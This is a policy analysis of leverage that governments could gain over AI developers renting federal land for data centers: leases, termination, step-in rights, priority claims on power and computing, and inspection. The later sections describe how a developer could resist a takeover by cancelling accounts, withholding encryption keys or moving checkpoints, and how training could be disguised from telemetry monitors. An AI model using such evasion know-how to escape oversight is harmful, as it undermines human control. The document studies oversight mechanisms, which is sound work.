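The tenant's deadline for clearing the site varies by location. On the Oak Ridge plot beside the national laboratory, the tenant must finish at least 24 months before the lease ends, which is impossible if the government ends it suddenly. On the former enrichment plant, the tenant has 24 months after the lease ends. At Idaho National Laboratory, the parties negotiate how long the tenant has after the lease ends, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

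These terms are harsher than those in the earlier eviction example, where the government paid $7 billion for half of the fixed works on a 1-gigawatt campus. If the government pays nothing, the loss before demolition costs rises from $11.2 billion to $18.2 billion when the campus provides 5% of the tenant's computing, and from $32.2 billion to $39.2 billion when it provides 60%.

### Termination for convenience

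When the government is buying, its standard fixed-price contract includes Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) clause 52.249-2, which lets the agency end all or part of the contract whenever a contracting officer decides that this is in the government's interest. The contractor then stops work, cancels its own orders and submits a bill.

Suppose an agency orders $110 million of work that will cost the contractor $100 million, then terminates after the contractor has spent $30 million. The contractor can recover the $30 million, a reasonable profit on it (say $3 million) and the cost of winding up (say $2 million), minus anything the agency has already paid. It does not get the other $7 million of profit it expected. If it would have lost money on the whole contract, it gets no profit and the settlement is reduced in proportion.

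Under ordinary contract law, a buyer who backs out owes the seller the profit on the whole deal. The government does not owe this because the contractor agreed in advance to a termination-for-convenience clause. The practice grew out of war contracts, since peace could leave the government with huge orders for equipment it no longer needed. Courts treat the clause as so basic that in *G. L. Christian* (1963) the Court of Claims read it into a construction contract that had omitted it. An agency buying computing would more likely use a shorter clause for commercial services, under which it pays for the share of the work completed and reasonable charges caused by the termination, but again not for future profit.

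Judges have disagreed about how freely an agency can use this power. In *Torncello v. United States* (1982), the Navy had promised a contractor its pest control work at some housing projects, then gave the work to a cheaper provider it had known about before signing. The Court of Claims held that the Navy could not rely on termination for convenience to excuse this, because an agency that could drop a contract for any reason would have promised the contractor nothing. The lead opinion would have required a change in circumstances since the signing.

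The Federal Circuit narrowed that rule in *Krygoski Construction v. United States* (1996). The Army Corps of Engineers had hired a company to demolish an abandoned missile site in Michigan, found far more asbestos than it had expected, and ended the contract to seek new bids. The court upheld the termination and limited *Torncello* to cases in which the government never intended to keep its promise. In other cases, a contractor has to show bad faith or an abuse of discretion, and courts start from a strong presumption that officials act in good faith.

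An AI developer selling computing to an agency would therefore have little protection if the agency ended the contract after a dispute over safety testing. The agency could probably justify this by showing that it no longer trusted the service. The developer would have a better case if internal messages showed that officials wanted to punish it, or had signed only to gain leverage over it. Even so, the developer would lose only the profit on one customer's future orders, usually far less than it would lose from eviction.

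### One site under two contracts

A ground lease is not a procurement contract, because the government supplies the land and the company pays. The FAR covers the purchase of supplies and services with public money, and its definition of supplies excludes land. The government's right to terminate for convenience and the tenant's right to a termination settlement are therefore not automatic and depend on the lease and the leasing statute. *Torncello* and *Krygoski* do not directly apply either, although a tenant could try a similar argument, since every federal contract carries an implied duty of good faith.

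A single campus can still fall under both sets of rules. The Air Force says in its *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* that a unit wanting to use a data center on a base would negotiate a separate agreement outside the lease. The Air Force could then end its purchase of computing, pay a settlement and leave the tenant on the land. If it ended the lease instead, the company could no longer supply computing from that site, so the purchase would probably end too.

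The distinction between a lease and a purchase is less clear when the rent is computing. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in exchange for each lease, the Army will get a dedicated part of the data center's computing power for AI-driven weapons and decision-making systems. Section 2667 allows this because it lets a military branch accept, as rent, services related to what happens on the leased property. Computing provided as rent falls under the lease, so a tenant that stopped providing it would be in default and could lose the whole site. If the Army had bought the same service separately, the tenant would have risked only the purchase contract. Lawyers may still dispute whether a lease whose main purpose is to obtain computing is really a purchase.

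Tenants may need a third agreement. According to Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*, the Energy Department has historically encouraged tenants at Idaho to sign separate service contracts with the company that manages the laboratory. Losing those services could disrupt a campus even if its lease were secure.

### What lenders demand

A site operator usually borrows much of the cost of a data center and repays it from years of rent. The lender takes the building as security, but the building stands on someone else's land, so it's worth little to the lender without the lease. If the government can revoke the lease on 90 days' notice, the lender could lose its security even if the borrower has never missed a payment. If the chance of revocation were 2% a year, it would come to about 26% over a 15-year loan.

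Lenders therefore ask for protection before they put in money. The Navy lease contains most of what they usually want. When the government sends the tenant a notice of default or termination, it must send the lender a copy at the same time, and the notice has no effect until it does. The lender can cure a breach on the tenant's behalf. If the lease ends anyway, the lender has 60 days to ask for a replacement lease on the same terms for the rest of the original term, subject to a national security review.

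Lenders also want revocation at will removed, because these protections help little if the government can revoke the replacement lease too. The Navy agreed to remove it, and the exception in section 2667 exists for such cases. The government can therefore revoke freely while the land is empty and the tenant has little to lose, but it gives up that leverage just as the tenant starts spending billions.

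A host could refuse and look for a technology company that can pay for a campus with its own cash. That company would still be putting billions into buildings it could lose in 90 days, so it would probably want the same promise or a much lower rent.

The government also has some control over the lending. At Oak Ridge, the tenant needs written approval to pledge its lease or the project's revenue as security. The Energy Department may also guarantee the loan through its Loan Programs Office. It would then have a good reason not to evict the tenant, because ending the lease would damage the security for a debt it might have to cover. But the law generally bars these guarantees for projects that receive other federal support. The exception for projects on federal land requires the tenant to pay fair market rent entirely in cash, so a tenant that paid in computing would probably not qualify.

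### From notice to removal

In a hypothetical case, a site operator leases part of a military base for a 1-gigawatt campus, under the same clauses as the Navy lease. The operator has built $14 billion of halls and cooling plant, mostly with borrowed money. An AI developer rents the halls under a sublease and has filled them with $30 billion of its own chips. Both companies fall out with the government over how the developer trains its models, and the government wants them to leave.

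Because the lender has put in its money, the government can no longer revoke the lease at will. It could claim that it needs the land for federal use, if it still has a usable right to do so after the financing. Otherwise it has to find a breach, such as the developer letting another company use part of the building without the government's written consent.

The government notifies the operator and the lender on the same day, giving them 60 days to cure the breach. Both will press the developer to remove the other company, because they could lose the building over something the developer did. This pressure may get the government further than dealing with the developer directly. But if the breach is easy to cure, the other company moves out and the government has to start again.

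If nobody cures the breach, the government sends a notice of termination after day 60. Under the Navy's terms, the sublease ends immediately when the lease does, and the government owes the developer nothing under the lease. The lender then has until about day 120 to ask for a replacement lease, and signing it should take about another 30 days. If the lender goes ahead, the data center gets a new operator. The developer could lose its space, or the new operator could rent the halls back to it, since a lender with an empty data center will want a paying customer. The government would have to approve the new sublease, but under the lease it may not unreasonably withhold consent.

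If the lender abandons the project, the government can take over the buildings without paying for them or order the operator to remove them. The developer can take its chips, because the Navy lease waives any government claim to the tenant's equipment and the chips don't belong to the tenant anyway. The cooling plant could count as equipment or as part of the building, and the parties would have strong reasons to dispute which it is.

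Anyone who refused to leave could force the government to seek a court order to remove them. That might take months, and the developer could keep using the chips in the meantime if it still had electricity.

Even without a court case, this process is slow compared with a training run. A developer that received a notice of breach could often finish the run before the lease ended, or copy its latest checkpoint to another site and continue there. Under the Navy lease, the government can shorten the 60 days or terminate at once if the tenant is in breach and the government decides that safety or security requires it. A government that mainly wanted to stop a dangerous training run would have to rely on that exception, or on a power to take over the site temporarily.

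## Step-in rights, or taking over operation without taking title

A landlord that can't wait months for an eviction may want a step-in right, which lets it temporarily take over a facility's operation without taking title to it. The tenant keeps its lease and buildings, and gets control back once the problem is over.

Eviction ends the tenant's right to be on the site and leaves the landlord with a facility that someone else has to restart. In a receivership, a court appoints a manager to run a business or property, usually to protect creditors. A government can use its public powers to seize a facility without a contract with the owner, as American presidents did with factories in wartime. A contractual step-in right exists only if the owner agreed to it beforehand.

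### What a step-in clause contains

The British government has long used step-in clauses in private finance initiative (PFI) contracts, under which private companies finance, build and run hospitals, schools and prisons in return for a regular fee. HM Treasury's *Standardisation of PFI Contracts* (2007) gives standard wording for these contracts. The public authority can step in, even if the contractor has done nothing wrong, when it reasonably believes that it must act because of a serious risk to health, safety, property or the environment, or to carry out a statutory duty.

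The authority has to give written notice of what it will do, why, when it will start and how long it expects to take. It can then take that action and any further action that becomes necessary as a result, and the contractor must give reasonable help. If the contractor is not at fault, the authority keeps paying the full fee, even for services the contractor can no longer provide. If the contractor's breach caused the problem, the authority deducts its own costs from the fee.

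The UK government's *Model Services Contract* (2025), which covers outsourced services such as IT, is a better guide to handing control back. The authority announces the date it plans to do so, and the supplier submits a plan for resuming the service for the authority to approve.

A land lease would need different payment terms, because the tenant pays the government. The clause would have to settle whether the tenant still owes rent, who buys the electricity and who compensates the AI developer for lost computing. At the earlier estimate of $0.7 billion a month for a 1-gigawatt campus, a government that promised full payment for a no-fault step-in could rarely afford one.

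Lenders often have a step-in right of their own. They sign a direct agreement with the public authority, which must then warn them before it ends the contract over the contractor's default. The lenders can appoint someone to take the contractor's place, fix the breach, and then leave or pass the contract to a new company. They do this to protect their loan, while the authority steps in to protect the service or the public. These aims could conflict at a data center, since the lender wants the halls to earn rent and the government may want them switched off, so the contracts would have to settle whose right comes first.

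It is unclear whether any American lease or solicitation for an AI site contains a step-in clause for the government, because the public notices omit most lease clauses. The emergency clause in the Navy's hospital lease comes closest, but it depends on a power to take over the premises that must come from elsewhere, such as a statute.

### British Steel

Britain created such a power in 2025. British Steel runs the country's last two working blast furnaces, at Scunthorpe in northern England. In March 2025 its Chinese owner, Jingye, turned down £500 million in state aid for switching to electric furnaces and began consulting on closure. Officials then learned of cancelled orders and diverted cargoes of raw materials. A blast furnace that cools down is costly and complicated to restart. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe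 site* (2026) reports that the business department had no legal power to intervene at that point. Parliament returned from its Easter recess on Saturday, April 12, and passed a law granting that power the same day.

The UK's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* lets the business secretary direct a steel company to keep using equipment that is at risk of falling idle, if this is in the public interest. If the company disobeys or seems likely to, the secretary can do anything the company could do to keep the equipment in safe use. The secretary can enter by force, hire staff and appoint directors, and the law treats everything done this way as the company's own act. Anyone on the premises must give the help that the secretary reasonably requires, and refusing without a reasonable excuse can lead to two years in prison. The government can charge the company for taking control. Compensation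 for the company is optional, and the act has no end date.

Officials and their advisers from the accounting firm EY reached the site that evening. The government barred Jingye's representatives from the premises and from the company's accounts, and British Steel had an interim chief executive two days later. By the end of January 2026 the department had issued 17 instructions. Its team at the site had ten roles, so the department depended on British Steel's managers and roughly 4,000 employees, who knew how to run the furnaces and still had the same employer. Even so, the National Audit Office found that production fell short of the weekly plan almost every week.

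The department had spent £377 million by then, or about £1.3 million a day, and had intervened without a clear exit strategy. By July, the business secretary put the cost at £640 million, according to InDaily's *UK nationalises British Steel in 'public interest'* (2026).

The government never handed the plant back. It said it could not agree on a sale with Jingye (UK government, *New legislation gives government power to bring British Steel into public ownership*). A second act moved the company into public ownership on July 16, 2026, fifteen months after the takeover (Railway PRO, *British Steel enters public ownership to safeguard UK steel industry*, 2026). An independent evaluation is to decide whether Jingye receives any compensation (ABC News, *UK nationalizes Chinese-owned British Steel to protect nation's steelmaking capacity*, 2026). Jingye was still demanding it in late August (Arnoldi,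 *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international investment*, 2026).

The government did this without being British Steel's landlord. A legislature could take over a data center on private land in much the same way, so a step-in clause mainly saves a host government the time and political effort of passing a law. The tenant would also find it harder to challenge a power it had accepted in its own lease.

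### Nexperia

The Dutch government tried a lighter form of control over Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. On September 30, 2025, the economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act for the first time since it became law in 1952. The government believed that Nexperia's chief executive was improperly moving money, technology and production equipment to a foreign company he controlled. The order barred changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, activities and staff for a year, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The minister could also block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia or Europe's chip supply (Government of the Netherlands, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025).

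This was a veto rather than a full step-in, since Nexperia's own managers kept running its factories. In *Bedrijfslevenbeleid* (2025), a letter to parliament from the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, Karremans described the state's role as a supervisor's and denied having taken control. An Amsterdam court went further in a separate case brought by some of Nexperia's directors. It suspended the chief executive, gave a temporary director the deciding vote and placed all but one of the company's shares under an administrator, which is much closer to a receivership.

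On October 4, China restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which cut and package silicon wafers made in Europe. Some customers ran short of chips and had to stop production. Karremans suspended the order on November 19, after 50 days. By then, China had begun to allow exports again. Nexperia still had to report any transfer of production equipment or know-how between its sites.

The dispute has outlasted the order. In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered an investigation into Nexperia's management (Nexperia, *Update on company developments*, 2026). A Chinese court later froze $318 million of Nexperia's assets (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*). Nexperia is now seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants for allegedly building a rival supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip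 supply chain*, 2026). In November the Amsterdam court told Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no force in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026).

The Dutch minister could stop decisions at headquarters but could not make a plant in China ship chips. A government that took over an AI campus could have a similar problem, because the campus depends on software, passwords and engineers that are mostly elsewhere.

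### Taking over an AI campus layer by layer

If the government stepped in at the hypothetical military-base campus described earlier, where the AI developer owns the chips, each layer would be harder to take over than the one below it.

| Layer | What a government team would need | Who has it | Could the land lease supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling | Technicians, control-system passwords, fuel and repair contracts, operating permits | The site operator, sometimes with a separate power company | Mostly |
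| Cluster | Administrator accounts, network engineers, suppliers' software licenses and support | The AI developer | Only if the sublease and supply contracts contain matching terms |
| Training software | Code, training data, licenses to use them, engineers who know the run | The AI developer | Perhaps the code and licenses, if the developer agrees, but not willing engineers |
| Model weights | A stored copy, the encryption keys, a license to use the model | The AI developer | Only if the developer agrees to give up the keys |

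**Power and cooling.** The operator signed the lease, so the lease can require it to keep its technicians at work and hand over its passwords. Any power company on the site would also have to agree to the same terms. At Paducah, for example, a clause that bound only Brookfield, the campus operator, would not give the government control of NextEra's gas plant.

A government team could unplug the cluster's chips, but it would need administrator accounts to run anything on them, and the developer may be able to cancel those accounts remotely. The team could wipe the machines and set them up again, but that would end the training run. The team would also still need the chip supplier's software, and the license might not cover a new user.

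At Scunthorpe, the people who understood the furnaces worked on the site for the company the government had taken over. The engineers who understand a frontier training run work for the developer, often in another city, and could easily find other jobs. A contract can oblige the developer to help, but American courts do not normally order unwilling employees to work.

A developer can encrypt its stored copies of the weights, the numbers that make up the model, and keep the keys elsewhere, so a team that had the disks might be unable to read them. The developer could agree to leave the keys with a third party, who would release them in a step-in. It would have good reason to refuse, since the weights may be worth more than the campus and the government could keep a copy. The government could later return physical equipment such as a cooling plant, but nobody could be sure that it had deleted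 every copy of the model.

### A step-in halfway through a training run

Suppose the government steps in on day 45 of a 90-day training run. It can try to keep the run going, save its state and then halt it, or cut the power.

To keep the run going, the team needs at least the first three layers, and it also needs the keys if it has to restart from an encrypted checkpoint. Modern training software recovers from many faults by itself. Meta's 2024 technical report lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, but engineers had to intervene substantially only three times. A friendly developer could therefore keep a run going under government supervision with little extra effort. A hostile one could stop the job remotely or withdraw its engineers, and the team might be stuck at the first serious fault. Even if the run finished, the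 team would need the developer's help to judge whether training had gone well.

Halting the run cleanly takes one cooperative engineer, who saves a last checkpoint and stops the job. If no engineer cooperates, the team can have the operator's technicians cut power to the chips while leaving the cooling and storage on. The last automatic checkpoint should survive, and the government can preserve it without being able to read it. The team might first have to disconnect the site from outside networks to stop the developer from deleting the saved copies.

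An abrupt stop would waste little work. If the software saved a checkpoint every hour, the run would lose half an hour of training on average. Based on Epoch AI's cost estimate, that half hour would cost about $0.5 million at a 1-gigawatt campus, while each idle day afterwards would cost about $23 million.

Halting a training run takes far less cooperation than finishing one, because a run needs power, machines, software and people at the same time and stops if any of them is missing. The government's own tenant controls the power, so a land lease could give the government nearly everything it needs to halt a run, perhaps for safety reasons, but very little of what it needs to finish one. At British Steel, by contrast, the government had to keep the furnaces hot to avoid serious harm to the plant.

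A step-in clause in a lease would have to reflect this difference. The steel act allows directions only to secure the continued and safe use of equipment, so a clause copied from it might not let the government switch off a working cluster. The Treasury's trigger, a serious risk to health or safety, would fit better, but the developer could dispute whether its training run posed such a risk.

A halt also affects only one site, so a developer with enough chips elsewhere could resume the run there. A developer without spare chips would be under much more pressure, because its losses would grow every day until it reached a deal. The government could end a halt within hours if the developer gave in, whereas an eviction is hard to reverse. That makes a halt a more credible threat than eviction, unless the lease makes the government pay for the idle time.

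## First claims on power and computing

A priority-use claim gives a government the right to take power or computing from a facility ahead of other customers, either always or in an emergency. The tenant stays in charge of the facility, whereas a government that steps in takes charge of all of it. Several of the US military's offers to data center companies include a priority-use claim.

Leverage depends most on when the government can invoke its claim. An official can threaten to cut a tenant's power if the base can claim electricity at any time, but not if it can do so only when the public grid fails, which may never happen. Price also matters, since the government might pay the market rate, count the service as rent, or pay nothing.

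### Power for the base

In its October 2025 notice offering five bases, the U.S. Air Force required "the first right of refusal to power generation" at any project with its own plant. The trade outlet MeriTalk likewise reported the right without any limit to emergencies. The Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*, however, limits the right to grid outages and leaves the two sides to negotiate separately over any power the base takes.

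In an ordinary contract, a right of first refusal lets its holder match an outside offer before the owner sells to someone else. A data center that uses everything its plant generates has nothing to sell, so under that definition the Air Force might have no claim when it needed power. It presumably wants a right to receive the power on demand. But if the lease sets no price, a base commander could have to negotiate one with the only available supplier during a blackout.

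The Army asks for more. When it offered land for data centers in January 2026, its stated aim was the highest financial return. By June it was offering land for power plants at seven northeastern bases, and the U.S. Army's *RFP for Enhanced Use Lease (“EUL”) Opportunity Commercial Power Generation* (2026) added the aim of securing resilient power for the Army's own operations. These plants will normally sell to commercial customers. But according to the U.S. Army's *Army launches tranche II of Strategic Capital Initiatives focused on energy resilience* (2026), they must supply the base independently of the grid in any outage longer than four hours, and be able to do so for at least 14 days. The Army treats this backup power as a condition of the lease, not as the main form of rent, so the tenant apparently has to provide it on top of most of the rent.

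The Army set tighter time limits for restoring power in its November 19 request for nine more bases. A tenant's plant must be able to restore the base's power within one hour of an outage and keep it on for at least 14 continuous days, according to J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026). *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the Army's preference for "integrated" projects, in which the same plant could serve both the chips and the base. The outage requirement covers what the plant can do and does not by itself give the base priority over the data center if the plant can't supply both, though the lease may.

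The Army may later want more than 14 days. Cook reports that new Pentagon rules will require most bases to be able to operate for at least three months without outside supplies. A base that relied on its tenant's plant to meet that requirement could need the power for as long as the 90-day training run in the earlier example.

| Offer | What the military can claim | When | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
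| Davis-Monthan inquiry, March 2025 | 30 to 40 MW of power, perhaps some data processing | Off-grid operation for at least 7 days | Counts as rent |
| Air Force, five bases, October 2025 | Power, if the project has its own plant | Grid outages, though the notice has no such limit | Negotiated separately |
| Army, Fort Bliss and Dugway, 2026 | A dedicated part of the computing | Always | Counts as rent |
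| Army, seven bases, June 2026 | Power for the base | Outages over 4 hours, for at least 14 days | A lease condition, not the main rent |
| Army, nine bases, November 2026 | Power for the base | Within 1 hour of an outage, for at least 14 days | Not announced |

### What a base would take from a campus

The *Commercial Data Center RFI* (2025), an Air Force request for information about Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona, gives a rare figure for how much power a base might need. The Air Force asked companies about building a data center campus of 500 megawatts or more on up to 620 acres. It wanted the base to be able to run without the grid at 30 to 40 megawatts for at least a week. The companies would provide the equipment for this instead of paying cash rent.

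If the campus generated exactly the 500 megawatts it used, Davis-Monthan would take 6% to 8% of its power. The base would take 30% to 40% of the power from a 100-megawatt campus, the smallest size the Air Force wanted in its later offer. The Army's campus at Fort Bliss in Texas would need 3 gigawatts by 2029, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), and a base with Davis-Monthan's needs would take about 1% of that.

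These shares are for a campus that can generate all its own power. A 500-megawatt campus with only 100 megawatts of generators would lose most of its supply in a grid outage, and the base would then take 30% to 40% of what remained.

A government that paid the tenant the going rate for the electricity would cover less than a tenth of the tenant's computing costs. Over a week, 40 megawatts comes to 6,720 megawatt-hours, worth about $0.5 million at the price implied by Epoch AI's cost model. The computing that this power supports costs about $6.5 million a week to own and run.

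The tenant can offset the military's claim on power by building a bigger plant. At an assumed $2,500 per kilowatt, another 40 megawatts of gas generation would cost $100 million, which is under 0.5% of the roughly $22 billion cost of a 500-megawatt campus. Some campuses will need spare generators anyway, because a campus that does not draw on the local grid needs reserves for breakdowns and maintenance. Col. John Oliver, an Army official, says in Defense One's *The Army wants to build a better data center* (2026) that proposals for the Army's first data centers must include a power plan of this kind. So for a large campus, the military's claim looks more like a modest construction cost than a source of leverage.

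### Computing as rent

The Army's claim on computing at Fort Bliss and Dugway would apply every day. Truthout's *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers* quotes an Army spokesperson as saying that the Army will take "a key portion of the dedicated data computation capabilities" instead of cash. The companies can sell the excess commercially. The Texas Tribune reports that at Fort Bliss, the investment firm Carlyle would use most of the capacity for its own business and the military would have a more secure part.

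Rent for bare land may not buy much computing. The Department of the Army requires rent worth at least the appraised market value of the lease. If the 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss are worth $50,000 an acre and a fair yearly rent is 6% of the land's value, both of which are guesses, the yearly rent would be about $4 million. That would buy half a megawatt of computing at Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 million per megawatt. If the land were worth $1 million an acre, as it might be in a very busy data center market, the rent would be $83 million and would buy about 10 megawatts. That is a tenth of the 100 megawatts the Army hopes to have running there in 2027 and a third of 1% of the planned 3 gigawatts.

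The Army's "key portion" must therefore be a small part of the finished campus, unless Carlyle pays far more than the land is worth or the Army buys some of the computing separately. The portion's value will also be hard to estimate. Analysts told CoStar that rent in kind makes a project's income harder to predict. Chips also improve so fast that under a 50-year lease, a fixed dollar amount of computing, a fixed number of chips and a fixed share of the campus would soon differ widely in value.

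Leverage depends more on what "excess" means. If the Army gets a fixed set of machines, everything else is excess and the Army has no claim on it. Oliver described a campus of this kind to Defense One, with a commercial side and a classified side. An AI developer on the commercial side would be little affected by the Army's share. But if the lease gives the Army whatever it needs, the developer would be renting only what is left over, which would shrink if the Army's needs grew, as they would in a war. Neither the Army nor the companies have disclosed which arrangement they are negotiating.

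The Army may care less about hosting frontier training than about secure space for its own work. J News Network reports that the Army's first preference for the nine bases is hardened, physically isolated campuses built to the standard for Top Secret information, and its second is large AI data centers. An AI developer would find it very hard to train a commercial model in a building that most of its engineers lacked clearance to enter.

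The Air Force, by contrast, makes no claim on computing. In its Alaska offer, quoted in ClearanceJobs (2026), it reserves the option to buy computing and power from the data centers but forbids bidders to include such purchases in their plans.

### A claim during a training run

A campus that loses 8% of its power can lose less than 8% of its training. The operator can postpone less urgent work and lower the power limit on each chip, which usually reduces the chip's speed by a smaller percentage than its power use. These measures are not enough to absorb a 40% cut, so the developer would probably have to switch machines off.

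A government that uses its first claim on computing takes the machines themselves. If the developer's software can regroup the remaining chips, the training run restarts from the last checkpoint and continues more slowly. Otherwise, losing 8% of the chips stops the other 92%, because each chip needs results from the rest.

The table shows what happens if the government takes 40 megawatts of computing for 14 days from a campus that is training a single model. It uses Epoch AI's cost per megawatt and leaves out the time needed to restart.

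| Campus | Share taken | Training time lost if the run continues on the other chips | Cost of idle computing if the whole run stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 40% | 5.6 days | $33 million |
| 500 MW | 8% | 1.1 days | $163 million |
| 3 GW | 1.3% | 4.5 hours | $978 million |

If the training run continues, the lost computing costs about $13 million whatever the size of the campus. If the run stops, the loss grows with the size of the campus. A claim on 1% of a very large campus could therefore be trivial or extremely expensive, depending on whether the developer's software can keep the run going.

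Training software can recover from many hardware faults, and developers can keep spare machines. But developers would still want the lease to guarantee them enough warning to save a checkpoint and to let them choose which machines to give up. An official who could take any machines without notice could stop a training run by taking only a small share of the campus's machines.

### Displaced launches and borrowed aircraft

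The United States already has rules for taking capacity from rocket companies and airlines when the country needs it. Many commercial rockets take off from government ranges, so the government is a host there too. Under 51 U.S.C. 50910, once the government has committed to a date for a licensed launch, it can displace that launch only for "imperative national need." The Secretary of Defense or the head of NASA must make the decision personally, in consultation with the Secretary of Transportation. Congress must then receive an explanation within seven days, along with a schedule for promptly launching the displaced payload. The company does not have to pay the government for services tied only to the displaced launch, but the statute provides no compensation for the delay.

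Airlines get a better deal from the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. They promise aircraft and crews to the military in advance, and in return they get access to its peacetime transport business. The head of US Transportation Command can call up the aircraft with the Secretary of Defense's approval, in three stages that run from a regional crisis to national mobilization. The airlines keep operating the planes, and the government pays them for the flights. The military used the fleet in the Gulf War, in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and in the 2021 evacuation from Afghanistan, for which it called up 18 aircraft from six airlines.

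A similar reserve could work for the computing that answers users' requests, because an AI developer can lend some servers and run a slower service, much as an airline can lend three planes and fly the rest. A large training run is more like a launch. It needs many things in place at once, so if some are taken away, the developer may have to delay the whole run.

The launch rule would compensate a developer poorly, though. Even if the Fort Bliss land earned $83 million a year, waiving 14 days of rent would be worth about $3 million, but stopping a run on a 100-megawatt campus for those 14 days would cost $33 million.

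The limits on who can decide to use the claim might matter more to the developer than the money. A cabinet secretary who has to justify the decision to Congress within a week can't easily use the claim to punish a company over, say, a dispute about safety testing. The Army has announced no comparable limit on its claim to computing.

### Emergency orders to power plants

Some priority claims come from statutes and also apply on private land. Under the Defense Production Act, for example, a supplier must fill rated orders ahead of other orders. For electricity, the main authority is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which the Department of Energy can use during a war or whenever it finds that an electricity shortage or another cause has created an emergency. The department can order a plant to generate and deliver power, or order temporary grid connections, without notice or a hearing.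 If the companies involved can't agree on payment, federal regulators can set a just and reasonable rate. An order that conflicts with environmental law lasts at most 90 days, but the department can renew it.

The department traditionally used this power for short emergencies such as storms and heat waves. In May 2025 it began using it to keep aging plants open. It ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay available about a week before the owner planned to close it, then did the same for two units at the Eddystone plant near Philadelphia. It later renewed both orders. Campbell's owner, Consumers Energy, put the cost at $29 million for roughly the first five weeks, and regulators allowed it to recover such costs from customers across much of the Midwest. Michigan's attorney general argued that there was no emergency.

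The department's orders began to cover data centers in January 2026, when it authorized the Texas grid operator to call on backup generators at data centers and other large sites during a severe winter storm. A data center that switches to its own generators frees grid power for other customers and can keep its chips running. It is less clear that the department could make a campus switch off its chips so that its power plant could supply the public. A plant with no line to the grid couldn't do so until someone built one, but officials told The Washington Times that the Fort Bliss and Dugway campuses may sell spare electricity to local grids, which would require a connection.

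A tenant on a base could therefore face two federal claims at once. In a regional blackout, the commander might call for the base's 40 megawatts while the Energy Department ordered the same plant to send as much power as it could to the public. An Army promise in the lease might not protect the tenant from the department's order.

Hosting might also make such orders easier to justify. Tyson Slocum of the advocacy group Public Citizen warned in Truthout that any power plant on the same grid as a base could now conceivably count as necessary for national security. The department may not need that argument, because the statute is already so broad. A developer that moved to private land to escape the military's claims would still be subject to section 202(c), but an order under it could take only electricity and would not give the government the right to use the developer's chips.

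## Inspection, and what a landlord can learn from it

A threat to halt a training run works only if a run is under way, and an official outside the building may not know whether one is. Federal leases usually let the landlord inspect the site, but "inspection" can mean three separate rights: to enter the premises and look around; to examine equipment and records, such as by opening a server or reading the maintenance logs; or to observe what the machines compute, using sensors or software that can run for months without a visit.

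### What federal leases let the landlord see

Published descriptions of federal data center leases clearly support only the landlord's right to enter. The audit rights that Doran and colleagues describe come with procurement contracts, which a government does not sign when it only rents out land. The U.S. Department of Energy's 2025 description of possible lease terms covered costs and liabilities but not inspection of the computing.

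An Army lease can be worded more broadly. In a 2020 *Notice of Availability for Leasing*, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers offered 64 acres of Pennsylvania hay land under the same statute as the data center leases. The attached lease puts the tenant's use of the land under the "general supervision and approval" of a district commander, who can add rules later. It also counts subtenants as part of the tenant. If a data center lease had these terms, an officer could claim a right to examine how an AI developer uses the data halls. The developer would reply that it never signed the lease and that supervising land use does not include reading logs.

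The same lease requires the farmer to contact the local manager before removing any hay, so that the government can verify the quantity. The Army could similarly ask a data center for a monthly count of chip-hours. The U.S. Code lets the Secretary of a military department lease land on whatever terms the Secretary thinks will promote the national defense or the public interest. Emergency laws can also impose reporting duties, even without a lease.

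A host learns a lot about prospective tenants before signing a lease. The Army required bidders to submit a plan for handling cyber, physical and supply-chain risks, according to DefenseScoop. The Energy Department asked companies what their data centers would be for and how often they expected to replace the chips. The replacement schedule is useful to a landlord because a tenant has the most to lose just after installing new chips.

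### What a visit shows

An inspector walking through the halls can count the racks, note the chip models and estimate the most computing the site could do. The inspector can also check the locks, cameras and guards.

Network cabling also helps show whether a hall could be used for frontier training. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), explain that large-scale training links thousands of chips with very fast connections, while serving a finished model to users takes groups of dozens to a few hundred. Inspections combined with cameras could confirm how the groups are connected. A hall wired in small, separate groups is poorly suited to frontier training, but one wired for training can also serve users, so the cabling alone doesn't show which of the two it is being used for.

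A visitor may also find a breach of the lease. In the earlier eviction example, the government needed proof that the developer had let another company use part of the building. A second company's servers in a locked cage would be good initial evidence.

### Telling training from serving

A host has to measure the machines to learn what they are doing. In ordinary large-scale training, all the chips compute at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and repeat this cycle roughly once a second. Serving a model to users lacks this steady rhythm because requests arrive irregularly.

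A meter that records only average use over many minutes would miss this rhythm. *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) models a day of each kind of work and finds that average load is 98.7% of peak for training and 92.3% for serving. These profiles are synthetic, and a busy chatbot's load could easily be as steady as that of training.

Researchers got much better results in 2026 with faster or more detailed measurements. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. They built a classifier from examples of model training, model serving and other work. Over five rounds, they then devised ways to disguise training and taught the classifier to recognise them.

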